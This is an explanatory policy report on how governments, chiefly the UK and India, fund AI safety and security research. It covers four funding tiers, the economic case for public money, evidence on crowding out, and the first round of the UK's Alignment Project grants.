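# How governments fund AI safety and security research, from academic grants to mission projects with industry

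## What governments fund and how the four tiers differ

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) safety and security research to find out how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Most recipients are universities, companies and non-profit organisations. Awards range from £50,000 for one academic team to tens of millions of pounds for a programme with a single goal. They fall into four broad tiers: basic research, collaborative prototyping, product development and mission programmes. The tiers differ in who chooses the work, who does it and, above all, what the government can demand at the end.

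### Safety research and security research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. In July 2025, for example, the UK launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

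AI security research is work on protecting AI systems from attack and protecting people from the malicious use of AI. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which opened in November 2024, is one example. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the lab as a public-private partnership on risks "to and from AI", with members from universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. It began with £8.22 million from central government, as Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine, and ministers invited companies to add more.

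A body's name doesn't reliably show whether it funds safety or security research, so readers have to check the research questions of each scheme. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change that its parent department, DSIT (2025), described as a "reset". The new name covers the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Five months later the institute was leading the Alignment Project, which is safety research.

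### Research inside government and research outside it

AISI employs its own scientists, who test new AI models and publish their findings. This is research inside government, so the money pays for salaries and computing in a public body, and outside teams don't compete for it. AISI also runs the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government opened in 2025 and which gives grants of up to £200,000 to researchers elsewhere. A headline figure for AISI can therefore include both kinds of spending, but outside researchers can apply only for the grants.

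Some bodies fall between the two. IndiaAI, which runs India's national AI programme, set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre works through universities and other partner institutions. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will receive £100 million of public money but operate as an independent non-profit, as the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) explains. Ministers created the lab and chose its purpose, but its staff will not be civil servants taking daily instructions from a department. The four tiers cover money that government gives to bodies like these or awards through open competition.

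### The instruments and the vocabulary

A grant is money for a stated purpose, with no product owed to the funder in return. If the researchers do the work properly and find nothing, they have kept their side. A contract is money for a defined deliverable, and the funder can refuse a deliverable that does not meet the specification. The two can follow one another. In the IndiaAI Innovation Challenge of 2026, teams first receive support for a pilot inside a ministry; the best may then win a government work contract of up to two years and at most ₹1 crore, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding calls. (A crore is ten million rupees and a lakh is a hundred thousand. At the exchange rate of early 2024 a crore was worth about $120,000.)

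A prize pays only after someone has produced the result, so entrants bear the cost and risk until then. The Data Security Council of India's *Cyber Security Innovation Challenge 1.0* has five stages, from a written idea to a basic working product, and the judges cut the field to 50 teams and then to 20 along the way. Such contests suit students and small firms that can build something cheaply, but they do little for research that needs a year of salaries or a large computing budget before there is anything to judge.

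Several other terms recur in the conditions of an award:

- Cost share is the part of a project's cost that the recipient must pay. If a funder sets it at half, a project costing ₹2 crore receives at most ₹1 crore of public money.
- Overhead is the part of an award that pays for the institution's general costs, such as buildings and administration. With overhead at 25% of direct costs, an award of £200,000 leaves £160,000 for the research itself. Funders can cap it: the IndiaAI Safety Institute's 2025 call for partner institutions limited spending on overheads and travel and ruled out hardware purchases, according to TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*.
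- In-kind support is help other than cash: computing credits, access to a model, staff time.
- Background IP is intellectual property that a partner owned before the project began.

Additionality means the research that happens only because of public funding. AISI requires Challenge Fund applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is hard to check because applicants know far better than the funder what would have happened without the money.

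Funders rate a project's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), a NASA scale that runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (technology proven in use). According to the fundsforNGOs entry for an Indian deep-technology call, researchers formulate a concept and validate it in the laboratory at levels 2 to 4, and validate a prototype at levels 5 and 6. The scale suits a sensor or a battery better than it suits much AI safety work, because a method for detecting deception may reach level 6 for one model but need new laboratory work for its successor.

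### The four tiers

In the basic research tier, funders give grants to researchers, mostly in universities and non-profit organisations, to study questions whose answers nobody can yet turn into tools. The work is at about TRL 1 to 3. AISI's Challenge Fund, which makes awards of £50,000 to £200,000, is in this tier.

Collaborative prototyping is for laboratory results that have not yet been shown to work outside the laboratory. A university and a company build and test a working version together, which takes the technology to about TRL 6. Startup Grants India's *IIT Tirupati TIH Deep Tech Technology Development Projects (TDP)* describes typical terms: up to ₹1 crore per project and a strict limit of 12 to 18 months to move from TRL 2–4 to TRL 5–6. The call covers positioning and precision technologies, but the same structure would work for AI safety.

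In the product development tier, a firm turns a working prototype into something customers can buy, deploy and maintain, at about TRL 7 to 9. Funders often pay in stages separated by stage gates, which are planned points at which they decide whether to continue, change or stop a project. India's cancer-AI competition of December 2026 pays in stages. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission launches CATCH 2.0 to spur AI-driven cancer care solutions* (2026) reports that up to ten teams will receive as much as ₹50 lakh each for a pilot, and up to seven of them may then qualify for as much as ₹1 crore to deploy more widely. The competition's first edition drew 299 applications for ten places.

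A mission programme is a large, time-limited effort with one stated goal, central direction and several coordinated teams. It can span any range of readiness levels, because the goal determines what work is needed. In its purest form, it has a programme director, an official who runs the programme and has personal authority to choose, redirect and end projects. The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main example in AI safety.

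India's name for this tier is "mission mode". Indian administrators have used the phrase since at least the National e-Governance Plan of 2006, under which ministries ran 27 "mission mode projects" to put services such as passports and income tax online, each with defined objectives, deadlines and measurable outcomes. Research funders have since adopted the term and use it loosely. FSID's *Call for Mission Mode Project Proposals* (2024), from a foundation at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, invites publicly funded laboratories to work on the cybersecurity of power transmission. The state-owned grid company is a partner and the intended user, and the laboratories must deliver something it can use. ANRF, India's national research foundation, applies "mission-mode" to a call on AI for science and engineering in which university consortia compete for up to ₹30 crore over three years,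 or in rarer cases ₹50 crore.

The table compares the four tiers. Its amounts come from the schemes just described, most of which are not about AI safety, so they show orders of magnitude rather than typical funding levels.

| | Basic research | Collaborative prototyping | Product development | Mission programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Researchers in universities and non-profits | A university and a company together | A company, often with a first customer | Several teams of different kinds under one direction |
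| Award size and length | £50,000–£200,000 (AISI) | Up to ₹1 crore for 12–18 months (Startup Grants India) | Up to ₹50 lakh for a pilot, then up to ₹1 crore (IANS) | £59 million for a whole programme (Transformer); up to ₹30 crore per consortium over three years (ANRF) |
| Who chooses | Expert reviewers, on scientific merit | A panel with research and industrial members | The agency, often with the future user | A programme director or a central committee, by contribution to the goal |
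| What the recipient owes at the end | An honest account of the work, usually in publications | A prototype and its test results | A product that meets a specification | Progress towards the goal by fixed dates |
| Who owns the result | Usually the university | The partners, by agreement; each keeps its background IP | Usually the company; the government may take a licence | Whoever the programme's terms name; some funders require open release |
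| What counts as failure | Work not done, or done badly; a negative result is not failure | The prototype does not work outside the laboratory, or nobody takes it further | Nobody buys or uses the product | The programme misses its goal, even if every team did good work |

The last row matters most for accountability, because an auditor who applies the wrong test will misjudge how much money was wasted. They will find waste nearly everywhere in basic research if they judge it as a product, and almost none in a product if they judge it as basic research.

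### How real schemes straddle the tiers

The four tiers are an analytical division. Indian funders run calls that are close to each tier, some with a published funding ceiling, but different bodies run them for different fields, from cancer care to satellite positioning. Single calls tend to use coarser categories. For example, CySecK (2021), the cybersecurity centre of the state of Karnataka, had all applicants use the same form to mark their proposal as basic research, applied research or technology development.

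The ANRF call combines features of several tiers. It is labelled a mission but has no single goal. Applicants choose among 33 topic areas, from astrophysics to aquatic vehicles, and 12 set challenges. As in basic research, only academic institutions and recognised research laboratories can receive the money. Each consortium must include at least two such organisations and at least one outside partner, such as a company, hospital or non-profit. This resembles collaborative prototyping, except that ANRF doesn't pay companies. Teams must meet TRL milestones, and their main deliverable must be an open-source model or dataset. They can spend up to 70% of their budget on computing, which they must rent through a government service.

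Each of those choices is defensible, but together they weaken companies' incentive to join. A company that contributes staff and receives neither cash nor exclusive rights has a reason to join only if it expects to benefit from outputs that its competitors can also download. ANRF keeps the outputs open and public money out of company accounts, but probably loses some of the firms that would have done the most to put a prototype into use.

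ANRF runs a "leapfrog demonstrators" programme alongside its mission-mode calls, for technology that already works in the field and has evidence of adoption and a plausible business case. This is product development by the definitions above, although it belongs to the same family of programmes as the missions. Someone comparing two countries' "mission" budgets could easily be comparing university consortia in one with near-market demonstrations in the other.

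### How much money there is

The UK government announced its latest package on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) points out that the government published no total, and adds up the separate items to get £621 million.

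| Item in the UK package | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab; £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing of AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
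| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund for firms |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | AI research and government purchasing |
| Local partnerships | 30 | AI work under regional mayors |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Research on economic effects |
| Chip-design academy | 18 | Training |
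| Challenge prize | 15 | AI for public policy problems, healthcare first |

Most of this package funds work other than AI safety research. EconoTimes counts the first four lines, worth £415 million, as security, but three of them mainly pay for AI-based defences against pathogens and hackers of every kind. Only the £120 million for AISI, about a fifth of the package, goes mainly to studying AI systems themselves, and part of it will stay inside the institute.

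Companies also promised the package support that is not included in the £621 million. The Cabinet Office announced that OpenAI had promised the AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help. Both are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their contribution could be worth twice the public cash, but it is in kind, so the lab cannot use it to pay salaries. Its value in pounds also depends on prices that the companies set.

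India's headline total is larger but includes proportionally less safety work. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to Tech Observer, or about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate when the government launched it in March 2024. "Safe & Trusted AI" is one of its seven pillars, according to PIB's *IndiaAI Mission calls for proposals in Second EoI Round* (2024), but most of the mission's reported output comes from the pillars for building models and providing computing power. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 Indian foundation models for support and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, totalling about 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

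Philanthropists now give sums of the same order as governments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, awarded $160 million to Resolution, which works on alignment theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The UK's extra £120 million for AISI, the main safety item in a national package, is also worth about $160 million at the exchange rate Reuters used.

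The growth is recent. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count. Its overall totals don't measure its AI safety funding because they cover all causes. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all of them. According to Coefficient Giving, its largest announced commitments in 2026 are for global health, including $1 billion for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell and a $276 million grant, shared with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

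All these sums are small compared with the budgets of the companies whose systems this research examines. Reuters noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. That is about fifteen times the entire UK package.

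## Deciding whether public money is needed and at which tier

Governments have a case for funding research when it is worth more to society than to any firm that could do it. The size of that gap varies between research problems, so officials can't justify a particular scheme with a general argument for public funding. They have to work out whether the research would happen anyway and, if it wouldn't, which of the four tiers suits it.

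### The case for public funding

Safety knowledge spreads to firms that did not pay for it, an effect economists call a spillover. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, its competitors can read the paper or hire the researchers. The company bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it invests less than the total benefit would justify. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs, and concludes that firms probably undersupply it. This conclusion is an inference from how research markets usually work, not a measurement of AI safety spending.

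Rivals could share the cost of safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes research on managing AI risks as often being in rivals' mutual interest. But each rival gains by letting the others pay for it.

Harm to outsiders widens the gap. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

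The market rewards some safety work, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models where. One company supplies a general AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The supplier chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers, and they bear the damage when, for example, a chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little in the safety of the general model, because its fees return only part of the value this work creates. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which would harm many people who are not customers of any of these companies.

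For catastrophic risk, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what prevention would be worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones then multiplies three cautious guesses:

- a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size, an elasticity of 0.01;
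- the risk over the next two decades is 1%;
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption.

The share of GDP worth spending each year is roughly 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In a fuller version of the model, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations, but not when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a larger figure, at least 10% of consumption for a risk of about 1%.

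The elasticity is the least certain number here, since nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys. If it were a tenth as large, Jones's rough answer would fall to 0.18%. Both works also count every way of reducing the risk, not just research, and neither shows that governments have to pay for it.

Some research has no commercial buyer. *AI Forge*, a list of research challenges from DARPA, the US defence research agency, makes this argument about national security. It says soldiers and intelligence analysts need AI that works in life-or-death situations and meets strict certification standards. Such problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies work on other things and the problems stay underfunded. DARPA gives no measure of this underfunding, and it has an interest in the conclusion.

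Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) offer better evidence in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on improving human feedback and 24% on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 3% were on safety by design, which includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, and none were on the safety of many AI systems interacting. They also asked whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, regulatory compliance or products, and on that basis expected three areas to stay neglected: safety by design, interacting systems, and "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them. Methods for controlling untrusted AI systems also had no papers, but Delaney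 and colleagues left them off the list. Companies may start publishing in an empty category once they need the results. The count is now more than two years old, so a funder should repeat it rather than rely on its percentages.

Finally, the public needs some findings from people who don't sell the product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Companies have little reason to publish results that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Outside researchers can't see usage logs or incident reports, and academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication. A university grant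 therefore funds researchers who are formally independent but may still be unable to study the systems that matter.

### Objections to public funding

Frontier companies already do much of this research, with better equipment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any university that Strauss and colleagues tracked. Companies also pay academics. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists awards and joint centres for university research on alignment and frontier risks. This is a strong argument against publicly funding research that makes current products more reliable, but a weak one against funding work that *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns to universities because it is too speculative or long-term to attract shareholders.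 The argument doesn't apply to independent checks on the companies themselves.

Philanthropy may be faster than public funding. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide roughly two months after receiving a full proposal. The sums have kept growing. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, raised commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, lists a Coefficient Giving grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025.

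A philanthropist is usually the better funder for a small project that has to start this quarter. But a few people decide which topics get philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew. Some donors don't take applications. Manifund, a funding platform that keeps a directory of AI safety funders, notes that one foundation was hiring a programme officer for AI model safety while offering no way to apply for safety funding. Donors also can't give researchers security clearance or compel companies to hand over data. Governments can do both, but a government scheme that does neither and takes nine months to decide has little advantage over a donor.

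Safety work can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A funder can avoid much of the problem by declining to fund work with an obvious product benefit, which companies will fund anyway. This also saves money. But some benefits are unforeseen, so a funder of open-ended research has to accept some risk of advancing capabilities.

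### Making developers pay instead

Governments could require developers to do the research at their own expense. Gan (2026) cites several precedents in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips.

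Gan also models what a company would give up under an obligation. The company at first gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so any increase for safety must come from one of the other two shares. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the day when chips now used for research can serve customers. If customers would eventually receive more than 63.5% of the computing power, this delay is a greater loss than taking the extra share from customers now. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, early safety research using computing power taken from customers lowers the chance to 51%. Because the 75% is assumed, the result shows only that the source of the resources matters and that a company's own resources could support a great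 deal of safety work.

A quota for safety research would be hard to enforce. Regulators can measure computing power, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A company with a quota to fill would start with safety projects that also improve its products. A levy avoids this problem because the industry pays and a public body chooses the projects. But a levy is another way of raising public money, and the government still has to decide which tier to fund.

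Governments could also require insurance or set minimum safety standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that if AI developers had to insure themselves through a jointly owned mutual company, they would in effect share the cost of safety research, though it still describes public grants as essential. Minimum safety standards also raise investment in Tsoy's model, but strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Standards work best where a test for safety already exists, because they can't specify a discovery that nobody has made.

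### Whether public money displaces private money

If a company would have funded a project anyway, a grant for it may just free the company's money for something else. Economists call this crowding out, the opposite of additionality. The best evidence on it comes from outside AI.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Governments and companies both favour promising fields, so simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would mislead. The NIH, however, scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Success near the cut-off is close to chance, so some research areas receive more than expected. Azoulay and colleagues used this unexpected funding across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, and counted all later private patents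 on related subjects, whether or not the patents cited NIH-funded work. If public money had fully displaced private research, the total would not have risen.

Company patenting rose by 2.7 patents for every $10 million in public research funding. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A second method, which compares changes in funding within the same research area, gave 3.2 patents with much less uncertainty. These results make full crowding out unlikely. They don't show that companies spent more, because a company can patent more while spending less if public research makes its own work more productive. The $10 million might raise firms' market value by as much as $30 million, which Azoulay and colleagues regard as probably an upper bound.

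More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Counting only direct patents also misses most of the effect. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, 8.4% of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007 led directly to a patent, but about 31% produced research that a private patent later cited.

One agency may not be typical. Clancy raises this concern about studies of single programmes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked at the whole US economy from 1948 to 2021. They read the history of every major change in research appropriations at five federal agencies, kept the changes that economic conditions did not cause, and traced productivity over the next 15 years.

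| Effect of more federal research money | Non-defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Up about 0.2% for each 1% added to government research capital, after 8 to 15 years | No lasting gain within 15 years |
| Private research capital, per federal dollar | Up by at most 20 cents | Up by 85 cents after about five years, later down by as much as 88 cents |
| Where the money mostly went | More basic and applied research, more lasting support for universities | Mostly development, more of it in companies |

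Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%. They estimate that 1% more non-defence research capital raises output by about 0.06%, and this capital is worth 3.9% of GDP on average. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about $1.50 of extra output a year for each extra dollar of research capital, a return of about 150%. Much of the variation in the data comes from NASA during the space race. Without NASA, the estimated productivity gain is about the same size but considerably less certain.

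None of these figures is an estimate of the return on AI safety research. Patents and productivity don't measure accidents prevented, and gains that take 8 to 15 years are of limited use when companies replace their models every few months. Drug companies rely on patents to profit from public science, whereas AI safety researchers mostly publish papers and code. Displacement could also be worse in AI safety. If only a few dozen people can do a certain kind of work, a new grant may move them from one employer to another without adding any research.

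The studies still put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that public research money usually just replaces private money. They also give funders reason not to assume that secret work brings the same benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens think that classification and the emphasis on development may explain the weak results for defence. A classified AI security project can be worth its cost because it protects a power grid, but its backers shouldn't also promise large gains for the rest of the economy.

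### Five questions for choosing a tier

The arguments above reduce to five questions, which a funder can answer for a specific research problem before designing a scheme.

1. Would someone else pay? Ask the main companies and donors whether they would fund the work this year, and check whether it would improve a product. If they would pay, public money is justified only for a part that needs independence from them.
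2. Is the principle known? If nobody can explain why a method should work, a contract for a working tool is premature. The problem belongs in basic research.
3. Is there a named user? This means an organisation that has agreed to try the result, with a person responsible for doing so. "Regulators" or "industry" is not an answer. Without a user, a prototype is likely to end as a demonstration.
4. Does the work need assets that only companies hold? These include model weights, usage logs and very large training runs. If it does, a company has to be a partner or grant access. If it doesn't, a university or small firm can work alone.
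5. Can the end state be tested? If outsiders could run a test that shows whether the goal has been met, the government can pay by results. If the goal also depends on several teams' work fitting together, a mission programme becomes worth its extra management.

The table applies these questions to four problems.

| | Theory for supervising systems more capable than people | Interpretability tool for operators | Deepfake detector for courts | AI system with mathematically verified safety limits |
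|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else would pay | In part | For developers' needs, not operators' | For banks and media platforms, less for courts | Little |
| Principle known | No | In part | Yes | For some components |
| Named user | No | Yes | Yes | Needs one per application |
| Company-only assets | Not for theory | Often | Rarely | For some components |
| Testable end state | Only by proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a defined application |
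| Tier | Basic research | Collaborative prototyping | Product development | Mission programme |

The supervision problem arises when an AI system's work is too hard for people to judge. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who is right. Companies invest heavily in human feedback, but Delaney and colleagues judged debate too early in its development to help with deployed products. Open Philanthropy argued that most current techniques assume an AI system can't completely outsmart its overseers, and that doing without this assumption would take fundamental research, but it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has since changed the case for public money, so a government should look for lines of theory that Resolution is not pursuing. Researchers can test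 ideas by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but success there doesn't prove that people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves. Because there is no reliable final test, a government can't buy a guaranteed solution, so it should fund good work through grants.

Companies may not fund the interpretability tool, even though interpretability made up a quarter of their safety papers, because those papers mostly serve developers and researchers. DARPA wants tools that let an operator predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour during a mission, which it says requires turning academic proofs of concept into robust mechanisms. Some of this work requires access to a model's internals. Matthew Marge, who manages DARPA's AI Forge programme, said in its announcement that research needing both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work is hard to pursue in a company or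 a university alone. AI Forge therefore pairs university teams with frontier companies. A fair test would give some operators the new tool and others a simpler one that looks only at inputs and outputs, then compare how well they predict failures. The comparison matters because Open Philanthropy observed in 2025 that interpretability methods had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals.

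The courts' detector needs less science and more engineering. Banks and media platforms already have reasons to buy detection software, so public money should cover only the additional things courts need: published error rates, a record of how each result was produced, and updates when new image and voice generators appear. A detector with a high accuracy rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. It will flag 19 fakes and 49 genuine recordings, so nearly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. If the contract required only "95% accuracy", the court service would have to pay in full for this detector. The court service should instead specify the false-alarm rate it can tolerate and have an independent laboratory test the detector on recordings the supplier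 has never seen.

A system with mathematically verified safety limits needs a description of the world in which it acts, a precise statement of what it must not do, and a proof that its actions stay within those limits. Delaney and colleagues counted only two company papers on safety by design. The work is also expensive for a donor. By Transformer's figures, the Safeguarded AI budget was more than six times Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight. Teams on separate grants could produce a good proof method and a good model of, say, an electricity grid that don't work together, so someone needs the authority to make the teams agree on a common design. A computer can check the proof but not whether the description of the grid is accurate or the stated limits cover everything that could go wrong, so the final test has to include trials by engineers who run real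 grids. If no grid operator will agree to take part, the funder should keep the work in basic research until one does.

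## Funding basic research through academic grants

The first round of the UK's Alignment Project, in 2025 and 2026, is a good guide to how academic grants for basic research work and where they go wrong, because its organisers published the rules, the timetable and many of the numbers.

### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the call for its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and occasionally more. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* put two research questions first: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI also invited researchers who had never considered the subject before.

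The first stage was an expression of interest, due on 10 September. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier publications, products or other outputs. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later, on 17 September. With more than 800 applications, meeting that date would have meant screening about 160 each working day.

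According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, assessors used five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's research priorities;
- feasibility, including clear objectives and a realistic budget;
- innovation beyond incremental improvements to existing work;
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a route to practical use;
- the ability of the team to deliver with the resources it asked for.

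Innovation and tangible output can conflict as funding criteria. A mathematician with a new idea about supervision may score well on innovation but have no tangible output to promise, while a team extending a familiar method can promise outputs confidently. The weight given to each criterion therefore determines how much basic research a fund supports, and funders should set the weights before reading applications.

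Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them with the research plan, the budget and the account of how the project would reduce risk. This help matters most to newcomers. An economist, for example, may have a useful method but not know which alignment problems are still open, and a specialist can explain them. But sponsors may steer unusual ideas towards what they already believe, or come to favour proposals they helped write. AISI addressed the second problem by giving the final assessment to a panel independent of the sponsors.

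The Alignment Project pooled money from governments, philanthropists and companies. As well as the panel's review, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so funding for a proposal the panel rated highly could still depend on one funder's interests.

AISI grant recipients signed a standard, non-negotiable agreement. Most projects were to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones, and made advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle to do so. If it spends £40,000 a month and each payment arrives a month after the claim, it has to find £80,000 from elsewhere. The milestones also make the grant a little more like a contract. Theorists rarely know in month one what they will have proved by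 month six, so a milestone such as "test two approaches and report on both" suits them better than a promise to prove a particular theorem.

### Sixty awards, three months late

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and the funders chose 60 of those, or 59%. The overall success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. Most applications were rejected at the first stage, on the basis of a form with 1,200 words of argument.

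Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives an average award of about £450,000. This is approximate because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the £27 million in February 2026 as money available for alignment research, while AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described it as the amount awarded to "over 60" projects. Awards could also include computing credits, so the average cash payment may be lower.

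AISI had planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after the application deadline. The UK government made the awards public on 19 February 2026, 23 weeks after the deadline, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some winners may have heard privately before then.

A shortage of money probably explains part of the delay. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote after the review that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. The fund had started with just over £15 million, and by February its organisers had raised £12 million more, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Raising money after seeing the applications nearly doubled the fund, because donors could see what they would be paying for, but applicants had to wait without knowing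 how many awards there would be. A funder could avoid most of this uncertainty by guaranteeing a first group of awards from money already in hand and keeping a ranked reserve list for later contributions.

The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. AISI described three of them in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.
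- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the economics of rules and incentives. They model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study what a system should remember or deliberately forget, since designers can control an AI system's memory in ways that have no human equivalent.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With today's methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. If the new method works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

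Only the first comes from an organisation devoted to AI safety. The other two show that university grants can bring established academics and their methods into the field, which a larger budget for an existing safety group usually can't do. Applications came from 42 countries, but the awards went to only eight.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Because the field is so small, the people best able to advise a fund often belong to organisations that apply to it. A fund should publish its rules on when advisers must stay out of a decision, although this overlap is not itself evidence of favouritism.

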